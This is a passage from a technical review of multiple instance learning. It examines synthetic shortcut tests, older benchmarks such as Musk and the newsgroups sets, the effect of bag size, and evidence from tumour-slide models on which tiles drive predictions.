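This is close to the 0.828 of MI-SVM and the 0.818 of mi-SVM, a related method. The explanation looks right, though the number of items accounts for less of the score than Raff and Holt suggest. Detecting whether a bag has any item of the kind near 3 would alone give an AUC of 0.75, since half the negative bags have none. The extra draws from the tail add only 0.09.

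The same calculation works on test 3. A model that scores each bag by its most extreme item near 2 should get an AUC of 0.75 in training. At test time, positive bags should still score above the half of the negative bags that contain only the other kind, but almost always below the half with 35 to 40 items near 2, which gives an AUC of 0.52. MI-SVM got 0.518. A model that scored both kinds highly and picked the most extreme item of either should get about 0.07, and mi-SVM got 0.054. Because scoring only one kind highly keeps half of the comparisons correct, MI-SVM passes test 3 even though it apparently relies on the statistic that the test was meant to expose.

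mi-Net also takes a maximum over instance scores, but its results on test 2 are hard to explain. Its AUC went from 0.999 in training to 0.000 at test. Raff and Holt attribute this to overfitting, with the network dividing up the range of maximum values too finely. But overfitting should not be able to push a model of this type below 0.5 on test 2. Take any positive test bag and remove the planted item and all but one of the concept items, chosen at random. What remains has the same distribution as a negative test bag. Removing instances can only lower the maximum or leave it unchanged, so positive bags must score at least as high as negative ones on the whole. A test AUC of 0.000 means that the network or the data differed from the published description in some way. It is still true that mi-Net cannot represent the two-concept rule, but that follows from its design, and this score adds little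 to it.

### How much a pass or a failure proves

Raff and Holt state that their tests are "not certificates of correctness". Their best example is single-instance learning (SIL), which ignores the standard rule, gives every instance the label of its bag and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. SIL still scores 0.998 on test 1. Witnesses occur only in positive bags and the planted item only in negative training bags, so SIL's labels happen to be right for both. On test 3, where both kinds of concept item occur in both classes, its score falls to 0.180.

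Raff and Holt count the Hopfield model among the five prominent deep models that each fail at least one test, but it fails none under their own two-part criterion. Its training AUC is below 0.5 on tests 1 and 3, and its test AUC is above 0.5 on test 2. The model learned almost nothing in training, with AUCs of 0.495, 0.540 and 0.493 on the three tests, even after they tried different numbers of layers and model sizes, so the results are best read as uninformative about this model.

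Some pass/fail results also depend on differences too small to matter. With 10,000 test bags, half of them positive, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.006. mi-Net fails test 3 with 0.496 and CausalMIL passes test 2 with 0.500, though both scores are consistent with random guessing. Attention pooling's 0.477 on test 3 is about four standard errors below chance, so the reversal is probably real, but it is small compared with GNN-MIL's 0.000.

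With a fixed cut-off at 0.5, scores of 0.602 and 1.000 also count as the same result. CausalMIL passes all three tests, but on the second and third it clearly has not learned the intended rule. Raff and Holt accept this because its designers never meant it for two-concept problems. They argue that a model should have to pass only the tests for properties it is supposed to have. A model intended for the standard rule would then have to pass only test 1, which a size-only baseline passes.

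Failures are more informative than passes, but a failure on test 3 doesn't show what the model was using, because size, count and share all reverse together. GNN-MIL's training AUC of 0.995 is higher than the 0.94 that counting concept items would give, so it must also have been using something else. It may have learned to distinguish the two kinds in bags of up to 14 items and then behaved unpredictably on bags of 36 or more, which it had never seen. That would still be an error under the two-concept rule, but a different one from having learned to count.

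The false signal in test 1 is also far stronger than most shortcuts in real data. The planted item appears in every negative training bag and in no positive one, and its values are far outside the range of all other items. Networks rely on it over the true signal, as research on shortcut learning would predict. The test shows that these designs can learn to rely on an item's absence, which mi-Net cannot do. It does not measure how often they do so on tissue slides, where a false signal is usually weaker and has exceptions.

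### A model that passes all three

Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues, including Raff and Holt, ran the same tests on their own model, VSA-MIL, in *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (2025). The model has the standard rule built into its structure and had test AUCs of 0.987, 0.873 and 0.915.

Dhrubo and colleagues describe it as the only method with non-trivial results on all three. The third score is the most convincing, because a model relying on size, count or share would have scored about 0 there, and one relying on the most extreme item of one kind only 0.52. The second score, 0.873, is harder to interpret, because a model could score about the same from bag size (0.85) or the share of concept items (0.88) without learning the two-concept rule.

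The library versions of the tests allow a closer look at what a model has learned. torchmil's *Multi-Concept Standard dataset*, its version of test 2, labels each bag and every instance in it, so a user could check which instances a model picks out. The published bag scores do not show this.

### When the evidence is spread over neighbours

A model can fall short of the intended rule even when no shortcut is available. In *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025) built a dataset to measure this shortfall. They consider Raff and Holt's tests the closest earlier work. Those tests draw instances independently, but neighbouring slices of a brain scan usually show parts of the same thing.

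The instances in each group come in a fixed order, like the slices of a scan, so the groups are not strictly bags. Each group has between 15 and 45 instances, and each instance has 768 features. In negative groups, every feature is standard normal noise. In a positive group, three neighbouring instances have one feature raised by 2. That feature is the same throughout the dataset, but the position of the three instances varies.

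A single raised instance is weak evidence. About 16% of raised values lie closer to the background average than to the raised average, and the same share of background values lie closer to the raised average. In a group of 30, that makes about five background values look raised. Summing three neighbours is much more reliable, because the sum of three raised values lies closer to the sum expected from background only 4% of the time.

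Since Harvey and colleagues know exactly how they generated the data, they can calculate the best possible classifier, known as the Bayes estimator. It considers every place where the three raised instances could be. With these settings, and with xᵤ for the value of the informative feature in instance u, the odds that a group of n instances is positive simplify to

$$\frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{negative})} = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{u=1}^{n-2}\exp\big(2(x_u+x_{u+1}+x_{u+2})-6\big)$$

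The formula divides by n − 2, the number of possible positions, so the ideal classifier uses the size of the group even though size is independent of the label. A high sum is more likely to occur by chance in a larger group, and the division corrects for this. If three neighbours add up to 6 and no other position contributes anything, the probability of a positive label is 97% in a group of 15 and 90% in a group of 45. A model that did not use size would be too confident about large groups.

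Harvey and colleagues trained several models on up to 10,000 groups, tuned each on separate validation data, and compared their AUCs on 1,000 test groups.

| Model | Gap to the best possible AUC |
|---|---|
| Max, mean and attention pooling | At least 0.04 with 10,000 training groups |
| TransMIL | At least 0.03 at every training size |
| smAP | 0.014 with 10,000 training groups |

The first three models treat instances separately before pooling, so some gap is unavoidable. TransMIL and smAP are designed to use context. smAP smooths the embeddings of neighbouring instances before attention pooling, and its remaining gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.022). The gaps depend on how clear the signal is. When Harvey and colleagues raised the feature by 4 or more, every model except mean pooling classified almost perfectly. When they raised it by only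 1 and trained on 400 groups, even smAP's AUC was about 0.1 below the best possible.

TransMIL's gap is more surprising because its design allows a classifier nearly as good as the best possible one. Harvey and colleagues built such a classifier by setting the weights by hand, but training did not find weights that good, even with 10,000 examples. They suspect that better regularisation, meaning stronger constraints on the weights during training, would help. They also found that an attention model did better when it combined neighbouring instances before pooling.

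Group size was unrelated to the label in both the training and test data, so counting could not have produced these gaps. For the same reason, a good score on this dataset is not evidence that a model would ignore size if size did predict the label.

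## Size and summary statistics in the older benchmarks

In a synthetic test, the experimenter knows which rule produced the labels, but for years researchers measured progress on a handful of small real datasets, most without instance labels. Researchers can check whether such a dataset requires the intended concept by giving a method too little information to apply that concept, such as only the average of each bag, and seeing how far its score falls.

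### The datasets

*Multiple Instance Learning with Bag Dissimilarities* (Cheplygina, Tax and Loog, 2013) gathers 14 of these datasets and lists their bag sizes. Eleven belong to the groups researchers have used most.

| Dataset | Positive bags | Negative bags | Instances per bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk 1 | 47 | 45 | 2 to 40 |
| Musk 2 | 39 | 63 | 1 to 1,044 |
| Fox | 100 | 100 | 2 to 13 |
| Tiger | 100 | 100 | 1 to 13 |
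| Elephant | 100 | 100 | 2 to 13 |
| alt.atheism | 50 | 50 | 22 to 76 |
| comp.graphics | 49 | 51 | 12 to 58 |
| Web 1 | 21 | 92 | 4 to 131 |
| Web 4 | 87 | 26 | 4 to 131 |
| Brown Creeper | 197 | 351 | 2 to 43 |
| Winter Wren | 109 | 439 | 2 to 43 |

The Musk sets come from the molecule problem of Dietterich and colleagues. Musk 2 averages 65 shapes per molecule, compared with 5 in Musk 1. In Fox, Tiger and Elephant, each bag is a photograph cut into segments and labeled by whether the photograph shows the animal.

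alt.atheism and comp.graphics are named after internet newsgroups, and each bag is a collection of posts. Only about 3% of the posts in a positive bag are on the target topic, which is one or two posts in a typical alt.atheism bag. In the web sets, a bag is a web page, its instances are the pages it links to, and the label records whether a particular user liked it. Web 1 and Web 4 contain the same 113 pages with the opinions of two different users. Brown Creeper and Winter Wren are bird species. A bag is a stretch of audio with several birds singing, and it is positive if the species is among them.

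### Methods that ignore the rule

Special methods for bags exist partly because ordinary classifiers did poorly on Musk in early experiments. Frank and Xu (2003), in *Applying propositional learning algorithms to multi-instance data*, presented evidence that ordinary classifiers need not do poorly. Their method, MIWrapper, copies each bag's label to all its instances, trains an ordinary classifier on the instances, and averages its predictions over each bag. It weights the instances so that every bag counts equally in training, whatever its size.

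*Simple MI* discards even more. It replaces each bag with each feature's average or, like the minimax kernel of Gartner and colleagues, each feature's minimum and maximum, then applies an ordinary classifier.

Foulds and Frank, in *Revisiting Multiple-Instance Learning via Embedded Instance Selection*, compared MIWrapper and the averaging version of Simple MI with eight other methods. One was MILES, which describes a bag by how close its nearest instance is to each training instance. The table gives the best accuracy in each group as a percentage.

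| Dataset | Simple MI (averages) | MIWrapper (copied labels) | MILES | Best of seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk 1 | 86.2 | 87.3 | 89.1 | 85.2 |
| Musk 2 | 83.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 | 84.7 |
| Elephant | 87.3 | 87.1 | 84.1 | 82.8 |
| Fox | 67.0 | 65.7 | 64.9 | 66.3 |
| Tiger | 82.9 | 84.3 | 81.7 | 82.2 |

On both Musk sets, the best of the seven others was EM-DD, which is built for the standard rule. It looks for a point in feature space near at least one instance of every positive bag and far from the instances of negative bags. Averaging each molecule's shapes did about as well. On the three animal sets, the best of the seven was a boosting method that averages over instances. Xu and Frank also found that methods that assume equal contributions from all instances are competitive on Musk.

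Only MILES on Musk 2 is clearly ahead, by about seven points, so averaging seems to lose something useful there. Part of the lead may come from a scaling parameter that Foulds and Frank reused after MILES's designers had chosen it for Musk 2. MILES does not follow the standard rule either, since it also uses evidence for a negative label.

Dong (2006), in *A Comparison of Multi-instance Learning Algorithms*, also found, on 15 datasets from five fields, that ordinary single-instance learners often gave the best result. Algorithms built for the standard rule had no significant advantage over those that treat all instances as contributing to the bag's label.

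Cheplygina and colleagues compared the minimax kernel with three methods built for the rule: EM-DD, mi-SVM and MILBoost, which combines instance predictions by noisy-OR. They also tested their own method, which describes each bag by its distances to the training bags. The next table gives the AUCs for each dataset and includes only the best of the three rule-based methods.

| Dataset | Best of three built for the rule | Minimax | Bag distances |
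|---|---|---|---|
| Musk 1 | 0.874 | 0.891 | 0.934 |
| Musk 2 | 0.869 | 0.890 | 0.954 |
| Fox | 0.676 | 0.581 | 0.605 |
| Tiger | 0.841 | 0.814 | 0.851 |
| Elephant | 0.890 | 0.882 | 0.931 |
| alt.atheism | 0.709 | 0.806 | 0.949 |
| comp.graphics | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.922 |
| Web 1 | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.760 |
| Web 4 | 0.812 | 0.867 | 0.737 |
| Brown Creeper | 0.954 | 0.941 | 0.955 |
| Winter Wren | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.995 |

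Minimax beats all three rule-based methods on five of the eleven datasets, including both Musk sets, and is within 0.03 of the best rule-based method on all the others except Fox. This is a good result for a method that doesn't record which values belong to the same instance. The ranking could change, though, because Cheplygina and colleagues mostly used default settings, and careful tuning might have helped the rule-based methods.

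The datasets are also too small to support fine distinctions. Musk 1 has 47 active and 45 inactive molecules, so an AUC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03 from the choice of molecules alone. In ten-fold cross-validation, each test fold contains about nine molecules, so one mistake changes the fold's accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

### Different distances, similar scores

Cheplygina and colleagues compared several ways to define the distance between two bags. One takes the distance between the closest pair of instances, one from each bag. Two others match every instance to its nearest neighbour in the other bag and take either the average or the largest of these distances. Another averages the distances between all pairs.

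The first tests of these measures used artificial data. In one dataset, each positive bag has a single witness. In another, the two classes have different but overlapping distributions, so every instance carries a little information. The table gives the AUCs of a support vector machine trained on the distances, with 50 artificial bags per class.

| Dataset | Closest pair | Average nearest distance | Largest nearest distance | Average over all pairs |
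|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, one witness | 0.986 | 0.839 | 0.461 | 0.664 |
| Artificial, two distributions | 0.929 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Musk 1 | 0.920 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.882 |
| Musk 2 | 0.940 | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.903 |
| Brown Creeper | 0.878 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.544 |
| alt.atheism | 0.500 | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Web 1 | 0.532 | 0.760 | 0.433 | 0.776 |

The choice of distance matters enormously when one witness decides the label, but hardly at all on the Musk sets. Cheplygina and colleagues conclude that the instances of positive and negative Musk bags are distributed differently enough for any of these statistics to separate the classes. Although Musk inspired the standard rule, its scores look much more like those for the two distributions than those for the single witness.

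The conclusion doesn't hold for every dataset. The closest-pair distance fails completely on alt.atheism because both positive and negative bags contain bland, nearly identical posts, so the closest pair is almost always two of these posts. On Web 1, two of the four measures do no better than chance with this classifier.

*Dissimilarity-Based Multiple Instance Learning* (Cheplygina, 2015) explains the high scores on alt.atheism. The features are word frequencies, so a post with unusual words is far from all other posts, and a bag with such posts is about equally far from every training bag. The distances therefore reflect how unusual a bag's posts are, which differs between positive and negative bags, rather than which training bags it resembles. Cheplygina tested this by measuring the average nearest distance in one direction only. Starting from the posts of the bag to be classified gave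 an AUC of 0.945, while starting from the posts of the training bags gave 0.707.

A classifier can therefore do well on alt.atheism by measuring how far a bag's posts lie from ordinary ones, without recognising atheism as a topic. The unusual posts may well be the ones about atheism, in which case the statistic and the concept give the same labels on this dataset. They would give different labels to a negative bag that contained a few equally unusual posts about something else.

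### What is known about bag size

Of these datasets, Cheplygina and colleagues report a clear relation between bag size and label only for Brown Creeper, where the correlation is above 0.5. If bag sizes were normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, a correlation of 0.5 would give a size-only baseline an AUC of about 0.80, which is strong but well below the 0.955 of their own method. The relation may also be legitimate evidence. Cheplygina and colleagues suggest that a species might sing only when many other birds are singing, and they advise checking whether such a relation is real or an error in how the data were produced.

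Musk 2 and the web data have the widest range of bag sizes. A distance normally satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. One of the distance measures, a divergence based on summed similarities, violated this inequality for 93% of the triples of bags in Musk 2 and 97% in the web data, compared with at most 13% in the other five datasets that Cheplygina and colleagues examined. They suspect that variation in bag size is the cause, because the measure adds up similarities instead of averaging them.

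The published formula only partly supports this suspicion. It divides the summed similarity of two bags by the square root of the product of each bag's similarity to itself. Replacing every instance in one bag with ten copies would multiply both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the measure would not change. However, size can still have an effect when the instances are all different. If each instance closely resembles only itself, a bag's similarity to itself grows in proportion to the number of instances, and the division corrects for only part of the growth in the numerator. Two bags of 1,000 would then look 100 times as similar as two bags of 10 from the same source.

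If the summed measure was sensitive to bag size, this did not visibly help it. With the support vector machine, its AUC was 0.874 on Musk 2 and 0.695 on Web 1, both lower than with the average nearest distance. This fits Cheplygina and colleagues' statement that bag size is not correlated with the label in either dataset. But they give no coefficients, and in Musk 2 a few molecules with hundreds of shapes could dominate an ordinary correlation. The AUC of a size-only baseline depends only on how the bags rank by size, so it could differ from 0.5 even if the correlation is near zero.

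The other distance measures also depend on bag size. A bag with more distinct instances is more likely to have one close to any given point, so nearest distances tend to shrink as bags grow. Cheplygina and colleagues say that averaging prevents a difference in sampling from affecting these measures, which is true if the extra instances are exact copies.

None of this establishes how much a model could gain from bag size on these benchmarks. Cheplygina and colleagues, Foulds and Frank, and Dhrubo and colleagues in their more recent comparison all omit a size-only baseline and don't report the sizes of positive and negative bags separately. The success of simple methods therefore doesn't show that they relied on bag size.

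A summary can also work when bags barely differ in size. In AjaxOrange, another dataset in the collection of Cheplygina and colleagues, the task is to find a bottle of dish soap in photographs. Each of the 1,500 photographs has 31 or 32 segments, and minimax still has an AUC of 0.911.

### Recent scores on the same data

Dhrubo and colleagues tested VSA-MIL, their model with the standard rule built in, on several of the older datasets. They call a model valid if it passes the first of Raff and Holt's synthetic tests. SIL, which copies each bag's label to its instances, is valid by this definition, but attention pooling is not. The table gives AUCs.

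| Dataset | SIL | mi-SVM | Attention pooling | VSA-MIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk 1 | 0.807 | 0.727 | 0.954 | 0.965 |
| Musk 2 | 0.791 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Elephant | 0.906 | 0.878 | 0.873 | 0.954 |
| Brown Creeper | 0.932 | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Web | 0.357 | 0.733 | 0.928 | 0.964 |

Dhrubo and colleagues describe VSA-MIL as the best of the valid models. It leads them on four of the five datasets here, but mi-SVM has a slightly higher AUC on Brown Creeper. Copying labels does worse than in the older experiments, especially on the web data.

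These differences are based on very few bags. The published accuracies on Musk 1 are all multiples of 1/19 and the AUCs are multiples of 1/88, which fits a test set of 11 molecules from one class and 8 from the other. If so, VSA-MIL's lead over attention pooling amounts to a single pair of molecules. On the web data, most of the scores fit a test set of 15 pages with one page in the smaller class. A model that always predicted the larger class would be 93.3% accurate on such a test set, the same as VSA-MIL.

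Such scores are unstable. For example, mi-SVM has an AUC of 0.982 on Musk 2 here but 0.815 in the experiments of Cheplygina and colleagues, who used repeated cross-validation and possibly different settings.

Dhrubo and colleagues argue that invalid models can score higher on benchmarks by using signals that the rule forbids. This is plausible, but these datasets can't test it. Attention pooling and VSA-MIL both rank every pair correctly on Musk 2, and the score doesn't show which signal each used.

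### Easy data or the wrong rule?

Methods that ignore the standard rule may do well because positive and negative bags in these benchmarks differ in so many other ways that a model doesn't need the rule, even if it is true. Or the rule may never have described the labels, in which case ignoring it isn't a mistake. Which explanation is more likely depends on the dataset.

In the newsgroups data, the rule holds by construction, since a bag is positive because it contains posts on the target topic. EM-DD still scores only 0.510 on alt.atheism. It assumes that the witnesses lie close together, but posts on one topic can use completely different words. A method built for the rule can therefore fail because of an additional assumption, so its low score is not evidence against the rule.

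The rule also holds for the birdsong, because a recording is positive whenever the species is audible. But the labels of some species correlate with each other at up to 0.7, so the songs of other species are also useful evidence.

The web data are a better candidate for the second explanation, since nothing suggests that one linked page decides whether a user likes a site. The standard rule probably doesn't fit the beach photographs in the same collection either. In their review, Foulds and Frank call it a good heuristic for many image tasks but warn that it may not apply to objects made of several parts, such as images and documents.

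Neither explanation fits the Fox dataset well. No method in the two older comparisons exceeded an accuracy of 67% or an AUC of 0.70 on it, so it is not easy, and such low scores provide little evidence about which rule would work.

Musk is the hardest to settle. The rule has a physical basis there, but all the shapes of a molecule have the same atoms and bonds, so even a shape that doesn't bind can indicate that another one does. This would explain why averages work so well even if the rule holds. Checking this directly would require knowing which shapes bind, which the labels don't record.

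## Evidence from tissue slides labelled as a whole

Pathologists have outlined the tumour in some collections of tissue slides, so researchers can often check which instances matter. They can delete the tumour tiles from a slide, or add them to a healthy one, and see whether a trained model's prediction changes. There is good evidence that models use tissue other than the tumour, and researchers have measured how much predictions depend on which tiles a model receives. There is much less evidence on whether models use the number of tiles itself.

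### From a slide to a bag

Most slide models use the same steps. Software removes the blank glass from the scan and cuts the tissue into square tiles. An *encoder*, which is a neural network, then turns each tile into a list of numbers. The encoder is usually a *foundation model*, already trained on a very large number of tiles. It is frozen, so training on slide labels changes only the layers after it, which pool the tiles' numbers and predict the label.

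*SCALE* (2026) applied the steps up to the encoder to The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection. Its 11,593 slides produced 156,264,256 tiles, or about 13,500 per slide, and the encoder turned each tile into 1,536 numbers. Bag sizes range from hundreds to tens of thousands of tiles, according to *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026).

The number of tiles per slide depends on the software as well as the tissue. *From Patches to Patients* (Boutaj, 2026) reports an average of 14,950 tiles for the lymph-node slides of CAMELYON-16. *BagShift* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports between 112 and 23,759 tiles per slide in the same collection, with a median of 5,137. Given that median and maximum, the average in *BagShift* can't be above about 14,400, so the two pipelines must have cut or filtered the slides differently.

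### Where differences in size come from

Some of the variation in tile counts reflects disease, and some comes from how people collected and processed the tissue.

| Source | Effect on the number of tiles | Disease or artefact? |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the tumour | A larger growth can mean a larger specimen | Disease, but irrelevant if the label only records whether there is any tumour |
| Biopsy or surgery | A needle sample is much smaller than a surgical specimen | Mixed, since the choice of procedure depends partly on the disease |
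| Hospital practice | Laboratories differ in how much tissue they put on a slide | Artefact |
| Tissue filter and tile width | Tiles half as wide quadruple the count | Artefact |
| Tile cap | Slides above the cap all produce bags of the same size | Artefact |

Capping the number of tiles per slide can remove most of the information about bag size. Yuan and colleagues used at most 512 tiles per slide in a set of lung cancers where the median slide had 7,945. More than half of the bags therefore contained exactly 512 tiles, so a model trained on them has little opportunity to learn a rule based on bag size.

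### Removing and adding tumour

Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, developed HIPPO, a method that edits a slide by removing tiles from its bag or adding tiles from another slide. The order of tiles doesn't matter, so the edited bag is still a valid input without painting over part of an image. They trained attention-pooling models on CAMELYON-16 with six encoders and tested them on 80 healthy slides and 49 with metastases. The best model with the UNI encoder classified all 129 correctly.

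They then removed every tile that overlapped a tumour outline from the 49 cancer slides. A model that relied on tumour would classify all the edited slides as healthy, but the UNI model still classified about 13 as cancerous. Nine of these had contained macrometastases, which are more than 2 mm across. With four of the other encoders, the models wrongly classified 8% to 14% of the edited slides as cancerous.

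The tissue around the tumour is part of the explanation. When Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also removed a margin of about 1 mm, the UNI model's error rate on the edited slides fell from 27% to 12%. Because the outlines may have missed some tumour cells at the edge, the team also took rings of tissue that began 256 µm outside the outline, each about 1 mm wide, and added them to healthy slides. For 7 of the 49 cancer slides, the ring alone was enough on average for the UNI model to predict cancer. A metastasis can alter the tissue around it, so this cue may be a real sign of disease. It is still not the intended concept, and a model that relies on it could miss a tumour that has not altered its surroundings.

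HIPPO also revealed problems with small tumours. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a single tumour tile, 128 µm wide, to each of the 80 healthy slides. Models with three of the encoders classified every slide as cancerous, but the UNI model missed 33 of the 80, despite its perfect score on the original test. All 80 trials used the same tile, so the result may not hold for other small tumours. The model with the RetCCL encoder detected this tile every time but found only 40% of micrometastases, the smaller kind of metastasis, when they were added whole to healthy slides.

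In some cases, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues could add up to 1.5 mm² of tumour, about 90 tiles, without getting a positive prediction. This is a worst case, because they had searched for the tiles with the least effect.

Harmless tissue can also make a model miss a tumour, which violates the standard rule that a slide is positive if any part of it contains tumour. One model missed a metastasis on a slide where its attention was mostly on fat, and it classified the slide correctly once the fat was removed. Adding the same fat to other cancer slides made each of five models miss between one and five tumours it had previously detected.

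### Planted colours

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also deliberately added a shortcut, similar to the ink mark in the earlier example. They put a blue square on every healthy slide and trained a new model, which classified the test slides perfectly. Its attention map highlighted the metastases, but removing them did not change its predictions, because the model was relying on the absence of blue. Someone who checked only the attention map would have wrongly concluded that the model was detecting the cancer.

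Attention can also mislead in less artificial cases. Across nine slide collections and nine model designs, Li and Su found that removing the most-attended tiles lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, by only 0.033. But a small effect does not prove that a model does not use those tiles, because others may contain the same evidence. In one collection of breast tissue, 73% of slides had at least two separate sets of eight tiles, each sufficient to preserve the prediction. It therefore matters that HIPPO removes all of the outlined tumour at once.

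In *From Correlation to Causation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted Raff and Holt's first synthetic test to CAMELYON-16. They made 20% of the tiles greener in healthy slides for training and in cancer slides for testing. Recolouring adds no tiles, so bag size does not indicate whether a slide contains the planted signal.

| Model | Ordinary test AUC | AUC after the colour moves |
|---|---|---|
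| Attention pooling | 0.805 | 0.007 |
| TransMIL | 0.835 | 0.001 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.812 | 0.000 |
| mi-Net | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| CausalMIL | 0.809 | 0.808 |
| FocusMIL | 0.871 | 0.868 |

The colour hardly affected the last three models, which take the maximum of tile scores. All eight models with attention fell below 0.5, including one designed to correct for confounders. The conjunctive model failed completely, although Jang and Kwon recommend that design for labelling instances.

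However, the green tiles in the training data appear only in healthy slides, where max pooling protects against them. If they appeared in cancer slides, a model could mistake them for tiles that show cancer. Liu and colleagues proved that max pooling ignores such factors, but they assumed that every staining or scanning condition in the positive slides also occurs in negative ones.

Max pooling also isn't enough to make a model work in new hospitals. Liu and colleagues trained on slides from three hospitals in a related collection, CAMELYON-17, and tested on slides from two others. mi-Net and CausalMIL scored about 0.51, compared with 0.79 for attention pooling. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to memorisation of individual training tiles. Their model, FocusMIL, which limits how much detail it can retain about each tile, scored 0.87.

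### Averaging tile scores

If models can classify slides correctly using the wrong tiles, one remedy is to choose the model whose tile scores best match the tumour outlines. Keshvarikhojasteh, Aubreville and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared models this way on CAMELYON-16, on breast cancers from TCGA and on skin tumours from dogs. One of their measures is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking of tiles and roughly the share of tumour tiles for a random ranking. The table gives the AUC for slide labels, then the AUPRC for tiles.

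| Model | CAMELYON-16 | Dog skin tumours | Breast cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of tile scores | 0.58, 0.78 | 0.98, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.79 |
| Attention pooling | 0.85, 0.59 | 0.99, 0.91 | 0.95, 0.82 |
| Max pooling of embeddings | 0.80, 0.23 | 1.00, 0.65 | 0.93, 0.61 |

Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues recommend averaging tile scores as a trustworthy baseline because it matches the outlines best across the three collections. By AUPRC, that lead comes entirely from CAMELYON-16, the one collection where averaging predicts slide labels barely better than chance. The comparison with the outlines uses only tumour slides, so a model can do well by ranking tumour tiles above the others within a slide, even if those tiles raise the average too little to distinguish the slide from a healthy one. Averaging predicts slide labels better on the other two collections, where the task is to tell types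 of tumour apart and tumour fills much of the slide.

Max pooling's low tile scores are partly due to how Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues measured them, because they credited only the tiles that supplied a maximum. For another model, which takes the maximum of tile scores, AUPRC on CAMELYON-16 rose from 0.20 to 0.55 when they used the scores of all tiles instead. But they also show a cancer slide that max pooling classified correctly while relying mainly on normal lymph-node tissue.

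### Molecular markers and hospitals

Models also predict molecular markers from ordinary stained slides. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* mentions receptor status in breast cancer and microsatellite instability, a sign of defective DNA repair. The labels for these markers come from separate tests, and pathologists usually cannot outline the tiles that show the marker, so it is harder to tell whether a model has learned the marker or something that accompanies it.

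Tumour grade, a rating of how abnormal the cells look, is an obvious candidate shortcut. Suppose half the tumours are high-grade, and the marker is present in 60% of these and 20% of the low-grade ones. A model that recognises only grade would predict the marker with an AUC of 0.71, but its AUC among tumours of the same grade would be 0.5. *Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection of Microsatellite Instability from Whole-Slide Imaging*, a review, warns of this kind of bias, in which artefacts or cell types often occur together with the label. The calculation shows how much grade could contribute, but establishing whether a particular model relies on it requires a comparison within each grade.

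Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used HIPPO on a model that predicts mutations in the IDH gene from brain-tumour slides. For mutated tumours that the model had missed, they searched for the tiles that most lowered the model's score. Removing the top 20% of these corrected 76% of the errors, while removing the 20% with the most attention corrected only 16%. The comparison favours the search, which selects tiles by their effect on the prediction. The search identifies the tiles behind an error but doesn't establish whether the model is responding to the mutation itself or to a correlated trait.

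The hospital of origin can act as a shortcut in the same way as grade. If two hospitals contribute equal numbers of slides, and 60% of patients at one and 20% at the other have the marker, recognising the hospital is enough to reach the same AUC of 0.71. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol on prostate biopsies, reports that clinical site and scanner correlated with cancer grade because researchers had selected patients differently for different cohorts.

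Encoders preserve information about which hospital a tile came from. Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images*, trained a linear classifier to identify which of five hospitals a lung-cancer tile came from. The classifier was right for 61.1% of tiles with features from the Phikon-v2 foundation model and 35.6% with features from a smaller model that they trained themselves, compared with 20% for random guessing. They had balanced tumour stage across the hospitals, so differences in stage are unlikely to explain these results.

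Combining the many tiles in a slide can make this clue much more reliable. Colour normalisation, which makes the staining of slides more alike, does not remove it. Sildnes and colleagues cite an earlier test of Phikon-v2 in which accuracy was 90% without normalisation and still 70% with it. Clusters of tiles from the same hospital show only that hospital information is available, although Sildnes and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the encoder uses hospital artefacts. Whether a marker predictor uses this information depends on what the later layers learn.

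### The same slide through different tiles

Computing limits or a different tissue filter can change which tiles a model receives after deployment. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by changing the selection of tiles while keeping the slide, its features and the trained model the same. They compared 128 tiles drawn at random from the whole slide with 128 neighbouring tiles around a random point.

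On PANDA, a collection of prostate biopsies, the model predicts a cancer grade from 0 to 5. Its agreement with the true grades is scored so that 100 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, and an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one. The model scored 94.13 with its usual bags of up to 512 tiles. With bags of 128 tiles, the score fell by 1.57 points when the tiles were scattered and by 17.96 when they were neighbouring. Training on such restricted selections still left a loss of 15.30 points with neighbouring tiles.

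Combining several neighbourhoods helps if the model processes their tiles together in one bag. With five neighbourhoods per biopsy, this scored 7.87 points higher than averaging five separate predictions.

CAMELYON-16 has tumour outlines, so Yuan and colleagues could check how often a selection still contained tumour. If tumour remains in a share s of the selections from cancer slides, and a model ranks those slides above every healthy one but guesses on the rest, its expected AUC is s + (1 − s)/2.

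| Selection of 128 tiles | Metastases | Tumour remains | Expected AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Macro | 100% | 1.00 | 0.994 |
| Scattered | Micro | 52.6% | 0.76 | 0.791 |
| Neighbouring | Macro | 42.9% | 0.71 | 0.747 |
| Neighbouring | Micro | 10.0% | 0.55 | 0.634 |

The loss of tumour tiles accounts for most of the fall in AUC. The measured values in the last three rows are higher than expected, possibly because the model also uses tissue around the tumour. However, only the difference for micrometastases with neighbouring tiles (about 0.08) is larger than the corresponding standard deviation between runs (about 0.05).

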